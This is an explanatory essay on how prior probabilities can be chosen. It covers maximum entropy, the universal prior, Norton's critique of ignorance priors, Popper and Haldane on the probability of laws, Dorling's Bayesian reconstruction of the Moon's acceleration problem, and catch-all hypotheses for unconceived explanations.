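The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for cases where we know something, but not enough to fix a prior. The rule is to choose, from the probability distributions that fit what we know, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If we know only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of 1/6. If we also know that its long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the higher numbers get higher probabilities, with about 35% for a six and 5% for a one.

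With a finite list of possibilities and no other information, maximum entropy gives the same prior as the principle of indifference, and someone still has to supply the list. For a continuous quantity, an analyst has to measure the prior's spread relative to a background scale. The most spread-out prior for the cubes gives a probability of 1/2 if the scale is length and 1/8 if it is volume. Knowing the average size of the cubes would add a constraint, but the analyst would still need a scale.

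Jaynes hoped that symmetry could supply the missing prior. He applied the idea to a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the nineteenth century, which is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are spread evenly around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is spread evenly, and 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the disc. Jaynes argued that, since the problem doesn't mention the circle's size, position or orientation, the answer shouldn't change when we vary them, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. Many people accepted this, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) derives all three answers from the same symmetries.

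### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior meant to work for every problem of prediction. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates the observations it predicts, and its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. A very short program can print a thousand nines, but one that prints a thousand random digits has to contain them all, so the nines start out far more probable. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) gives an equivalent description in which the prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a computer able to run any program prints it when given random bits as its program.

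This prior avoids two of the earlier problems. It can cover an infinite list of hypotheses, because the weights shrink as the programs get longer. It also gives a law without exceptions a probability above zero, because a short program can express "always the same". But it assumes that simpler hypotheses are more probable, which the principle of indifference does not. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data.

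Program length also depends on the programming language. But an interpreter, itself a program, lets a second language run programs written in the first. So a hypothesis's shortest program in the second language is never longer than its shortest program in the first plus the interpreter. The same interpreter works for every hypothesis, so switching languages can change any weight only up to a fixed limit.

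That limit can be very loose. Suppose hypothesis A takes 100 bits in one language and B takes 120, so A starts out about a million times as probable. If the interpreters in both directions take 50 bits, another language could in principle need 150 bits for A and only 70 for B, which would make B about 10²⁴ times as probable as A. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, and real interpreters are usually far longer. Evidence could reverse such odds, but a lot of it might be needed. If every new observation were twice as probable under A as under B, it would take 80 observations to make the two equally probable.

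Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for any short sequence of data, someone can choose a computer that predicts whatever continuation they like. They suggest using a "natural" computer, one without a long, arbitrary string built in, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. They also suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, so that the sequence is no longer short. This may well make the choice of computer unimportant, but it does so by supplying a very long record.

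### Can a probability express ignorance?

Every rule so far is meant to find the right probability distribution for a person who knows nothing relevant. Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks no such distribution exists.

His argument relies on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up, so that a claim and its negation total 1. He uses the statistician Glenn Shafer's example of whether there are living beings in orbit around the star Sirius. Suppose we know nothing about it. If a low number stands for a lack of grounds for belief, then "there is life" and "there is no life" should both get low numbers. But if the first gets 0.1, the second must get 0.9, and we have become confident that there is no life there without learning anything. A low probability therefore expresses disbelief rather than ignorance.

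Giving each possibility a probability of 1/2 works only when there are two, such as "life" and "no life". If we divide life into "only microbes" and "something larger", and are just as ignorant about those, then three mutually exclusive claims would each get 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If we give them 1/3 each instead, the probability of life rises to 2/3 because we described it in more detail.

Norton strengthens this argument with a thought experiment. A scribe has written a sentence on a folded piece of paper, and you have no idea what it is. You then learn that the scribe mistakenly wrote the negation of the intended sentence. This shouldn't change your opinion. The only probability that would stay the same is 1/2, but the Sirius example shows that we can't assign 1/2 to every claim we are ignorant about. So Norton keeps the principle of indifference but drops the assumption that the equal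 values are probabilities. In his scheme, certain truths get one value, certain falsehoods get another, and everything else gets a third, "ignorance". An either-or claim and each of its parts can all have this third value.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has argued that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so if we spread probability fairly evenly over them, something almost certainly exists. This near-certainty comes from counting descriptions of how things could be.

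Subjective Bayesians can accept most of this. For them a prior expresses an opinion, which doesn't have to represent ignorance. Norton replies that every prior then departs from what the evidence warrants, a consequence objective Bayesians can't accept. Many objective Bayesians now make more modest claims, and write of "reference priors" or priors "constructed by some formal rule" instead of ignorance priors. Others represent ignorance by a set of priors.

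Another reply appeals to betting. Someone with credences of 0.1 in life and 0.1 in no life would face a sure loss from selling the two $100 tickets for $10 each, just as someone whose credences total more than 1 would face one from buying. Norton answers that a person may decline to bet, and that how anyone bets doesn't change what the evidence about Sirius supports. The argument also assumes that a credence fixes a selling price. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a credence fixes only the price at which a person would buy, and someone who will buy at $10 but won't sell at that price avoids this loss.

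Huemer defends such priors as descriptions of a person's information. Giving life on Sirius and its absence the same probability means having as much reason for one as for the other, which is true of a person with no reason for either. He adds that without such priors, no amount of evidence can give a theory a probability, because we calculate a posterior from the probabilities that the theory and the evidence had beforehand. This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to start with no probabilities and end with some, but a weaker one to Norton, who doesn't think that all good evidence has to work through probabilities. He holds that the facts of a subject determine which kind of reasoning suits it, and that probabilities belong where those facts supply them, as the laws of radioactive decay do.

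### Choosing the possibilities by what explains what

Huemer also proposes applying the principle of indifference to the possibilities that explain the others when there are rival ways of dividing them up. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The probability of red is 1/2 if "on" and "off" are treated as equally probable, and 1/3 if the three colours are. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so Huemer's proposal gives 1/3.

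Huemer's answer to a puzzle much like the cube factory is less secure. Sue drove 100 miles and took between one and two hours. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over times, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds, from 50 to 100 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the trip took. But if Sue had picked her speed in order to arrive at a particular time, the intended length of the trip would explain her speed.

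For the cubes, the proposal makes the answer depend on how the factory works. The answer is 1/2 if the factory cuts each cube to a chosen side length, and 1/8 if it pours a chosen volume of metal into an adjustable mould. The puzzle doesn't include this information, and Huemer allows that there may be no right probability where neither description comes first. That seems reasonable, though it means we need some knowledge of causes before indifference can give an answer.

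Huemer mainly uses the proposal to defend the rule of succession. The yearly chance of an event explains which sequence of years we get, so the uniform prior belongs on the chance, and after 80 quiet years the probability of an event in the next year is 1/82 instead of 1/2. This works only if chances and laws govern events. The philosopher David Lewis held that laws are summaries of what happens. On that view, the events explain the laws, so every sequence is equally probable and past years don't change the probability for the next one. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject Lewis's view, but someone who finds Lewis convincing could just as well reject the proposal.

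Putting the uniform prior on the chance that explains the others doesn't settle the choice between months and years. The monthly chances explain the yearly one, the daily chances explain the monthly ones, and so on down to a rate at which events happen in continuous time. A rate has no upper limit, so a uniform prior over it can't add up to one. After 80 years without an event, such a prior still gives a sensible probability for the next year, 1 in 81, but with no record it gives no probability.

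Often nobody knows what the most basic level is. Chemists who spread their probability evenly over the possible arrangements of atoms would have had to start again on learning that atoms have parts. Huemer advises using the deepest level one knows about and, when a deeper one turns up, redoing the assignment as if one had known about it from the beginning. Conditionalization can't make that revision, because it only moves probability between hypotheses already on the list.

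## Can a scientific theory have a prior probability?

The philosopher Elliott Sober compares the hypothesis that a woman in Wisconsin has tuberculosis with Newton's law of gravitation. If the state has 60 cases among 6 million people, her prior probability of having the disease is 1 in 100,000. A positive test result that is 48 times as probable in the sick as in the healthy raises it to about 1 in 2,000. The prior for Newton's law would have the same kind of basis if someone had drawn our universe from an urn of universes and we knew what share of them obeyed the law, but no such draw took place, so we have no frequency to use.

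The Wisconsin figure precedes the test, but it is based on a count of cases. A physicist in 1687 also had earlier evidence, since Kepler's work on the planets had already made some theories of gravity more probable than others. But that evidence must have updated a still earlier probability. If we keep going back, we reach what Sober calls a first prior, which rests on no observations. We can stop at the count for the patient, because it gives a usable number by itself, but it's hard to see where to stop for the law of gravitation.

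### Popper's argument that laws have probability zero

Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute theories, thought that a universal law has a prior probability of zero. He treated a law such as "all swans are white" as an endless series of claims about individual swans. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, the probability that the first n are all true is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Giving each claim a higher probability only slows the decline. At 0.99 each, the probability that a thousand swans are all white is about 1 in 23,000. Under Bayes' theorem, no observation can raise a prior of zero.

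The argument depends on treating the swans as independent. Popper defended this by arguing that, before any observations, taking one white swan as a reason to expect another assumes some connection between swans, which is a fact about the world that logic alone can't establish. He added that the result doesn't need independence. Laplace's uniform prior makes past swans relevant to future ones but still gives a law without exceptions a probability of zero.

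Philosophers have disagreed about how much this argument proves. Contessa's *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* challenges two of its three assumptions. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replies that the argument doesn't need an infinite universe. It also reads Popper as attacking the idea that a theory's probability measures how well evidence confirms it, rather than Bayesianism as such. On this reading, Popper can accept that universal laws have zero probability and still say that we learn about them. He thought that a theory earns "corroboration" by surviving severe tests, and that corroboration is not a probability.

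But independence rules out learning from experience, as did the prior that made every sequence of years equally probable. Conversely, Jeffreys argued that a consistent person who gives a law a positive prior, however small, must learn from experience. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000, and each success the law predicts had a probability of only 1/2 beforehand. Every success then doubles the law's probability. Nine doublings take it to 0.512, and a tenth would take it above 1, which is impossible. So by the tenth success at the latest, the person must give success a probability above 1/2.

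Popper answered with coin tosses. For any run of tosses, we can write down one law that fits every toss so far and predicts heads next, and another that fits equally well and predicts tails. He was right that we can't be nearly certain of both, but each new toss needs a new pair of laws made to fit, and the priors of all these laws can't add up to more than 1. Nearly all of them must therefore have tiny priors, so we don't have to expect both heads and tails on the same toss.

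The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's obituary, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, credits a 1973 paper by Howson with showing that the logical probability of a law need not be zero. Rudolf Carnap's system lets past cases support predictions about new ones but gives laws a probability of zero. *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm 2013) adds a rule that revises this system as evidence comes in, so that an endless run of uniform cases has a probability above zero. These results show that a law can consistently have a positive prior, but they don't determine how large it should be.

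### Setting probability aside for a law

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that scientists give simpler laws more probability. One can list the candidate laws from simplest to most complex and give them priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that every law has a positive prior and the total never exceeds 1. The universal prior, which Hutter defends, does much the same by giving more probability to hypotheses that can be written as shorter computer programs, measured in bits.

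Popper objected that simpler laws can't be more probable. Every circle is an ellipse, so "planets move in circles" can't have a higher probability than "planets move in ellipses". He was right about those two claims, but they aren't rivals, since both are true if the orbits are circles. The rival to the circular law is "planets move in ellipses that aren't circles", and the rules of probability allow the circular law to be more probable than that. Popper thought it should be less probable, because there are far more ellipses than circles. That reasoning spreads probability evenly over shapes, so it again relies on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how we describe the possibilities.

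The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave the idea a simple numerical form in 1932, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Give the law a prior of 1/2. Spread the other half evenly over every possible rate of success, as Laplace did. If the law is true, n successes in a row are certain. If it is false, they have an average probability of 1/(n + 1). The Bayes factor is therefore n + 1, and even odds become n + 1 to 1, which is a probability of

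(n + 1)/(n + 2)

for the law. This is the same fraction that Laplace's rule gives for the next case alone. For the next case to be an exception, the law must be false and the case must also go the wrong way. Each of these has a probability of 1/(n + 2), so an exception has a probability of 1/(n + 2)².

The prior of 1/2 is a convention, and other choices give quite different results. The table is for 80 successes with no exceptions, and the prior probability not assigned to the law is spread evenly over the rates.

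| Prior for the law | Probability of the law after 80 successes | Probability that the next case is an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 89 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 1 in 149 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1 in 820 |
| 1 in 2 (Haldane) | 98.8% | 1 in 6,724 |

The spread of the prior over success rates also matters. Someone who doubts the law may still think exceptions are rare. If their prior favors high success rates, with an average of about 91%, 80 successes multiply the odds of the law by 9 instead of 81.

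Haldane's formula also assumes that the observed cases are typical of all cases. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate it with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked this for about 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers, but those are the smallest ones, not a random sample. The smallest cases can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, however far one counts, at least half of the numbers so far have an odd number of prime factors. This holds from 2 up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. Just before the failure, Haldane's formula would have given odds of about 900 million to 1 in favour of Pólya's conjecture.

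### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people who look for a theory's probability misunderstand the aim of science. In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, he takes the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Its negation, that fusion does not power the Sun, doesn't explain anything. So if the theory has an amount q of whatever quantity science tries to increase, the negation should have none. That quantity can't be a probability, because if the theory has probability q, the negation must have probability 1 − q.

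The argument works for a quantity that measures explanatory worth, but probability measures how likely a claim is to be true. A claim can be nearly certain without explaining anything, as with "The winning ticket isn't number 417." The probability 1 − q assigned to the negation of the fusion theory is the combined probability of the theory's rivals. One nineteenth-century rival was that the Sun shines because it is slowly contracting under its own gravity, which was a real explanation but turned out to be false. Some of the 1 − q also belongs to explanations that nobody has proposed, and it's much harder to say how much.

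Deutsch has a stronger case against the view he set out to refute, that science aims to raise our credence in true theories. If a high credence were all that scientists wanted, they should say as little as possible. "The Sun has some source of energy" is more probable than any theory about what the source is. Popper similarly argued that a theory which rules out more is less probable and easier to test.

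A Bayesian can give up that view of the aim of science and keep the probabilities, because scientists with two good explanations still have to judge which is true. From the late 1960s, a detector in a South Dakota mine found only about a third as many neutrinos from the Sun as expected. The shortfall could have meant that the models of the Sun were wrong, or that neutrinos changed on the journey into a kind the detector couldn't detect. Until later experiments showed that neutrinos do change, physicists had to decide how much to suspect each explanation, and credences are meant for such judgments.

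### Theories that scientists know to be false

Two of Deutsch's other points are harder to answer. He says that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, although together they contain a great deal of understanding. He also says that if we expect better theories to replace all our present ones, we should believe that the present ones are false, even though they are the deepest knowledge of physics we have.

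This problem is common in statistics. An economist comparing three equations for inflation knows that none of them is exactly right. If a prior is the probability that an equation is true, all three should get a prior of zero, and no data can raise it. Yet economists, biologists and others put priors on such models and get useful answers.

One way out is to assign the probability to a different claim. Newton's theory is false, but "Newton's theory gives the motions of the Moon and planets to within a certain error" may well be true. Dorling (1982) treats the theory this way in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, and remarks that whether a nineteenth-century scientist's prior for it was 0.6 or 0.9 isn't really a question of historical fact, because it depends on how much we take the theory to cover.

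The philosopher Olav Vassend instead changes what the probability means. On one reading he proposes, a hypothesis's probability is the probability that it is closer to the truth than the others under consideration. The economist's three priors can then add up to 1, because one of the equations must be the closest, barring ties. But closeness depends on what we want from a hypothesis. One equation may be nearly right in most years but miss every crisis, while another is always a little off but catches the crises. Vassend accepts that practical considerations partly determine which probabilities are reasonable.

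His reading also makes likelihoods harder to obtain. A true hypothesis fixes how probable the data are, but if the hypothesis is only the closest to the truth on a list, the data come from some process that isn't on the list, and we have to judge how far that process strays from the hypothesis. Jan Sprenger, another philosopher, avoids this by treating all the probabilities as conditional on one of the listed models being true, even though that supposition may be false. This keeps the usual calculations, but someone who ends up with a probability of 95% still has to ask what that number means if none of the models is true.

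### The success rate of similar hypotheses

Since Reichenbach held that all probabilities are frequencies, he needed a frequency for theories too. One option is to count how many of a theory's predictions come true. Popper pointed out that a theory refuted by half the cases would then have a probability of 1/2, even though it is plainly false. The better option is to set a theory's prior to the share of similar theories that have succeeded, just as the patient's prior is the share of similar patients who are sick. Wesley Salmon, Reichenbach's student, developed this proposal. He thought that when scientists call a new hypothesis plausible or far-fetched, they are roughly estimating this share from what they know about simple hypotheses, hypotheses that resemble earlier successes, and hypotheses from people who have often been wrong.

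According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had already explained in 1847 why people trust a new regularity much sooner than Laplace's rule allows. He argued that we have found uniform laws governing a great many things, so the first instance of a new regularity counts for as much as many instances would without that background. This gives some support to Haldane's decision to reserve probability for a law.

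Swinburne (2002), in *Bayes's Theorem*, looks for a standard in past judgments instead of past theories. He wants to rule out consistent but absurd opinions, such as near-certainty that the Sun will never rise again. To do so, he would study cases where scientists, historians and detectives judged the evidence correctly, and extract general criteria for how probable a hypothesis is. He thinks these criteria will often give rough values but sometimes exact ones, such as 0.5 for heads on the next toss when all we know is that the coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000. But we mostly recognise a correct judgment by how the case turned out, so his criteria also rely on a record of successes.

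There have been few serious theories of gravity to base a prior on, and Newton's counted as a success for two centuries. The proposal works much better in fields that test large numbers of similar hypotheses and later find out which ones were right.

Geneticists have used a prior probability to set a standard of proof. A genome-wide association study examines hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA differs, to find variants that are more common in people with a disease. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British group, assumed that the genome has about a million separate regions and that about ten of them have a detectable effect on a given disease. The prior odds that any one region has such an effect are then about 1 to 100,000. If a region with a real effect has an even chance of passing the test, and a region without one has a chance of five in ten million,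 passing multiplies the odds by a million, to 10 to 1 in favour of a real effect. With the stricter threshold that geneticists now use, five in a hundred million, the odds would be 100 to 1 if real effects still had an even chance of passing.

The figure of ten was a guess, and it depended on the size of the study. A 2022 study of height in 5.4 million people found more than 12,000 associated variants, most with very small effects. The share of true hypotheses in genetics therefore depends on how small an effect can be and still count.

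Estimates vary more in psychology. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets in which researchers bet on whether published findings would replicate. They used the prices, and how often such studies detect real effects and report false ones, to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true before anyone had tested it. These probabilities ranged from under 1% to 66%, with a median of about 9%. Valen Johnson and colleagues (2017) similarly concluded from replication results that more than 90% of the hypotheses psychologists test concern negligible effects.

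Later data from registered reports suggest a higher number. Journals agree to publish these studies before anyone knows the results, so failures reach print. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. If such studies detect 90% of true hypotheses and wrongly support 5% of false ones, about 46% of the hypotheses were true. But researchers probably reserve this much effort for ideas they take seriously, and many of the 71 studies retested published findings.

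The choice between these rates affects how to read a new result. Suppose a study would detect a true effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 9% to 61%, or from 46% to 93%.

### Rough priors for Newton's theory

For large theories we usually have only rough priors, but sometimes rough ones are enough. Dorling reconstructed a case from the history of astronomy. The Moon's motion speeds up over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. In the 1850s John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected calculation accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers barely changed their minds about Newton. Instead they gave up the background assumption that nothing, including the tides, was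 altering the Earth's rotation enough to matter. They measured time by that rotation, so a slowing Earth would make the Moon seem to speed up.

To some philosophers this looked like dogmatism. Dorling worked out what follows from Bayes' theorem. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption that the Earth's rotation is steady a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If both are true, the full observed effect is impossible. If something disturbs the Earth's rotation, the chance that the effect has the right direction and a size within 10% of the observed one is perhaps 1 in 20, whichever theory of gravity is true. In the remaining case, Newton's theory is wrong and the Earth's rotation is steady. Most rival theories couldn't account for such an effect either. Dorling estimated that astronomers would have given about 1/50 of their belief in rivals to theories that could,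 and these would also have had to predict the right size.

| Newton's theory | Steady Earth | Prior | Probability of the observation | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/50 × 1/20 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.02006. The two rows where Newton's theory is true contribute 0.018 of that, so the theory's probability falls from 90% to 89.7%. The probability of a steady Earth falls from 60% to 0.3%. The factor of 1/20 appears in every nonzero row, so it cancels out, and 1/5 or 1/100 would give the same result.

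A successful prediction does matter. If Laplace's calculation had been right, the same observation would have been certain given Newton's theory and a steady Earth, and would have raised the theory's probability from 90% to about 99.6%. Astronomers were consistent in treating the supposed success as a triumph and the later failure as a small embarrassment.

Dorling thought that scientists' priors for the steady Earth ran from a little under a half to about 0.99, and he also tried other values. The last two rows of the table below go further than he did and change the share of rivals that could explain the observation.

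| Prior for the theory | Prior for the assumption | Share of rivals that explain the observation | Theory afterwards | Assumption afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 56% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 21% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | All | 8% | 91% |

In the first three rows the assumption loses most of the probability, even when it started out more probable than the theory. So astronomers with quite different priors should all have first doubted that the Earth rotates steadily, and tides do in fact slow its rotation. The conclusion fails when many rival theories could explain what happened. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted, so the failed prediction greatly lowered the probability of Marx's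 theory, roughly as in the last row.

The result is therefore much less sensitive to the two priors than to the 1/50. Dorling based that number on his sense of what a nineteenth-century astronomer would have believed, and it includes an allowance for theories nobody had yet proposed.

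## How much probability belongs to causes nobody has thought of?

Dorling's figure of 1/50 had to cover rivals to Newton's theory that no astronomer of the 1850s had heard of. Bayesians usually put such possibilities into a catch-all hypothesis that none of the explanations proposed so far is true. The probabilities can then add up to 1 without assuming that the true explanation has already been proposed.

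The catch-all is hard to use, though. Its prior is a guess about how much we don't know, and its likelihood is a guess too, because "something else" makes no definite prediction. "The coin is biased" was also a composite hypothesis, but there we could list the possible rates of heads and average over them. We can't list the theories nobody has thought of or give each one a weight.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that shows how much depends on these guesses. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five test positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless. If she started at even odds and considers no other explanation,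 the probability that the kitchen is careless is now 99.99997%.

But five out of five is surprising even for a careless kitchen. The table shows the probability that the kitchen is careless once the list includes a catch-all, with the rest of the prior split evenly between "careful" and "careless". A likelihood of 1 in 32 means that, if something else is going on, each dish has an even chance of testing positive.

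| Prior of the catch-all | Its likelihood is 1 in 1,000 | Its likelihood is 1 in 32 | Its likelihood is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 84% | 14% |
| 1% | 94% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 4.4% | 0.14% |

In every cell, "careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", because the catch-all changes the probability of each named hypothesis by the same factor. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, suggested giving it no number. That lets the inspector say which of her two hypotheses is better, but not whether she should close the restaurant.

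### Estimating the prior of the catch-all

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if the right theory was among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that the history of science gives us reason to take unconceived alternatives seriously, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory their successors accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported it about as well as the theory they chose. One of his cases is Charles Darwin's account of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs, so that a parent's features help to produce the child's. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

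This argument relies on a record of similar cases, so it raises the reference class problem. Nineteenth-century theories of heredity may be a poor guide to theories that thousands of people have since tested with better instruments. Stanford accepts that we are often right to be confident that we have covered all the plausible explanations. His cases give good reason not to set the catch-all's prior near zero in fundamental science, but they don't determine its value.

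Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that a failed search for rivals to a theory is evidence for it. Nobody knows how many adequate rivals a theory has, but the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right and the more likely a search is to find none. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few rivals, and so more probable that the theory is right.

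For example, suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory has no adequate rivals, in which case it is right, and an 80% chance that it has four, in which case it has a 20% chance of being right. The theory's prior probability is then 36%. If a search has a 90% chance of finding a rival when there are any, its failure raises the theory's probability to 77%. If the search has only a 5% chance, its failure raises the theory's probability to 37%.

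Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge that scientists may find no rivals to a theory because the problem is hard, and that their result doesn't establish how strongly a failed search supports the theory. Stanford's cases suggest that searches for fundamental theories often miss the right one, which makes the support weak in the fields where people most want to use the argument.

### New theories and old evidence

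Bayesians have another difficulty when someone does think of a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' theorem seems to give this evidence no weight. Everyone already knew about the shift, so its probability was 1, both overall and given general relativity. When both probabilities are 1, the theorem makes the theory's posterior probability equal to its prior.

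One reply is that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory entails the shift, and this raised the theory's probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn sympathise with this reply but point out that it assumes the theory was already on the physicists' list, which it wasn't before Einstein thought of it. A hypothesis missing from the list effectively has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that.

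Their solution, open-minded Bayesianism, keeps a catch-all on the list and gives it a prior τ with no numerical value. The inspector splits the remaining probability evenly, so "careful" and "careless" each get (1 − τ)/2. After the five positive tests she can't calculate either posterior, because the overall probability of the evidence depends on the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood. These unknowns cancel when she divides one posterior by the other, which leaves the ratio of 3.2 million to 1.

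She then realizes that the strips may have been contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. She separates this hypothesis from the catch-all and gives it part of the catch-all's prior. She chooses the new hypothesis's prior as though she hadn't yet tested anything, then updates it on the old results. If she gives it the same prior as each of the others, it becomes 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, because its likelihood is 1. Assuming that one of the three hypotheses is true, contaminated strips now have a probability of 99.97%, and a careless kitchen has fallen to 0.03%.

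The inspector has tested no new dishes, yet the old results strongly support the new hypothesis. "Careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", so her earlier comparison of those two still holds. When no new hypothesis is being added, Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend leaving the catch-all out of the calculations and treating every probability as conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true.

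They accept that the method therefore never gives a theory's absolute probability. The inspector also has to choose a prior for contaminated strips after seeing the results that suggested the idea, and can't easily be sure those results haven't influenced the choice. If strips are contaminated in only one inspection in a thousand, the probability is 86% instead of 99.97%.

### When new theories keep arriving

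If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero, the probabilities they give to future observations will almost certainly approach the true ones as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, proved that the open-minded method lacks this guarantee, even if the true hypothesis is already on the list.

The trouble comes from false hypotheses that people write to fit the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and that hypothesis has nearly all the prior probability. After 30 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 30 results and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The new hypothesis gives the past results a probability of 1, while fairness gives them about one in a billion. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis becomes about a thousand times as probable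 as fairness.

More tosses will expose the mistake, but by then someone can propose another hypothesis of the same kind. If each gets half the prior of the one before, the catch-all's probability never runs out. If each is proposed after enough tosses, its perfect fit to them outweighs its small prior. These hypotheses then keep pulling the predictions away from 50%, however long the tossing goes on.

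Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the guarantee still holds if people stop proposing hypotheses at some point. They acknowledge that scientists mostly look for a new theory when the existing ones fit badly, not at every opportunity. A suitable prior would also help. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis that spells out 30 random tosses would start about a billion times less probable, which roughly cancels its advantage. But open-minded Bayesianism doesn't require such a prior.

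They solve this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the person's own probabilities did. Its posterior then equals its prior when it is introduced, and only later evidence can raise it. They also set a fixed total prior probability for all new hypotheses, and prove that under both rules the person's predictions for the next observation will almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

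The drawback is that old evidence no longer counts for new theories. The inspector would have to leave the probability of contaminated strips at one third until she had tested something else, and Mercury's orbit would not support general relativity. This seems too strict for Einstein's theory, since he didn't build it by adding a term to match that orbit, but it is quite sensible for the coin. Whether old evidence should count seems to depend on how people arrived at the theory, and neither version of the method takes that into account.

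### Putting numbers on unknown explanations in physics

Some physicists have tried to assign numerical probabilities to the unknown alternatives. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. From the late 1980s, many physicists expected to find these partners at energies that colliders could reach. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have found none. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, calculated how far this should have lowered physicists' credence in low-energy supersymmetry.

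Supersymmetry helps to explain several facts that would otherwise be coincidences. For example, the strengths of three of the fundamental forces almost meet when extrapolated to very high energies. Supersymmetry predicts this when combined with grand unification, the idea that the three forces are a single force at such energies. Dawid and Wells estimate the chance of it happening by accident at about 1 in 1,000. For each such fact, they also include the hypothesis that it has some other explanation, usually one that nobody has thought of.

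They gave this hypothesis a prior of 2.5% for a neutral physicist, the same as for a promising new theory with no specific support. This assumes that 1 in 40 such theories succeeds. They halved the prior for an optimist about science, who thinks that researchers have usually found most of the good ideas, and doubled it for a pessimist.

These small numbers limit how strong any one piece of evidence can be. If there is a 2.5% chance that an unknown explanation accounts for a fact, the fact has a probability of at least 2.5% even if supersymmetry is false. If supersymmetry predicts the fact with certainty, observing it can therefore multiply the odds of supersymmetry by at most 40. Dawid and Wells point out that it hardly matters whether the chance of the coincidence without an unknown explanation is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10¹⁶.

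| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for most of the unknown explanations | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Most that one such fact can multiply the odds | 80 | 40 | 20 |
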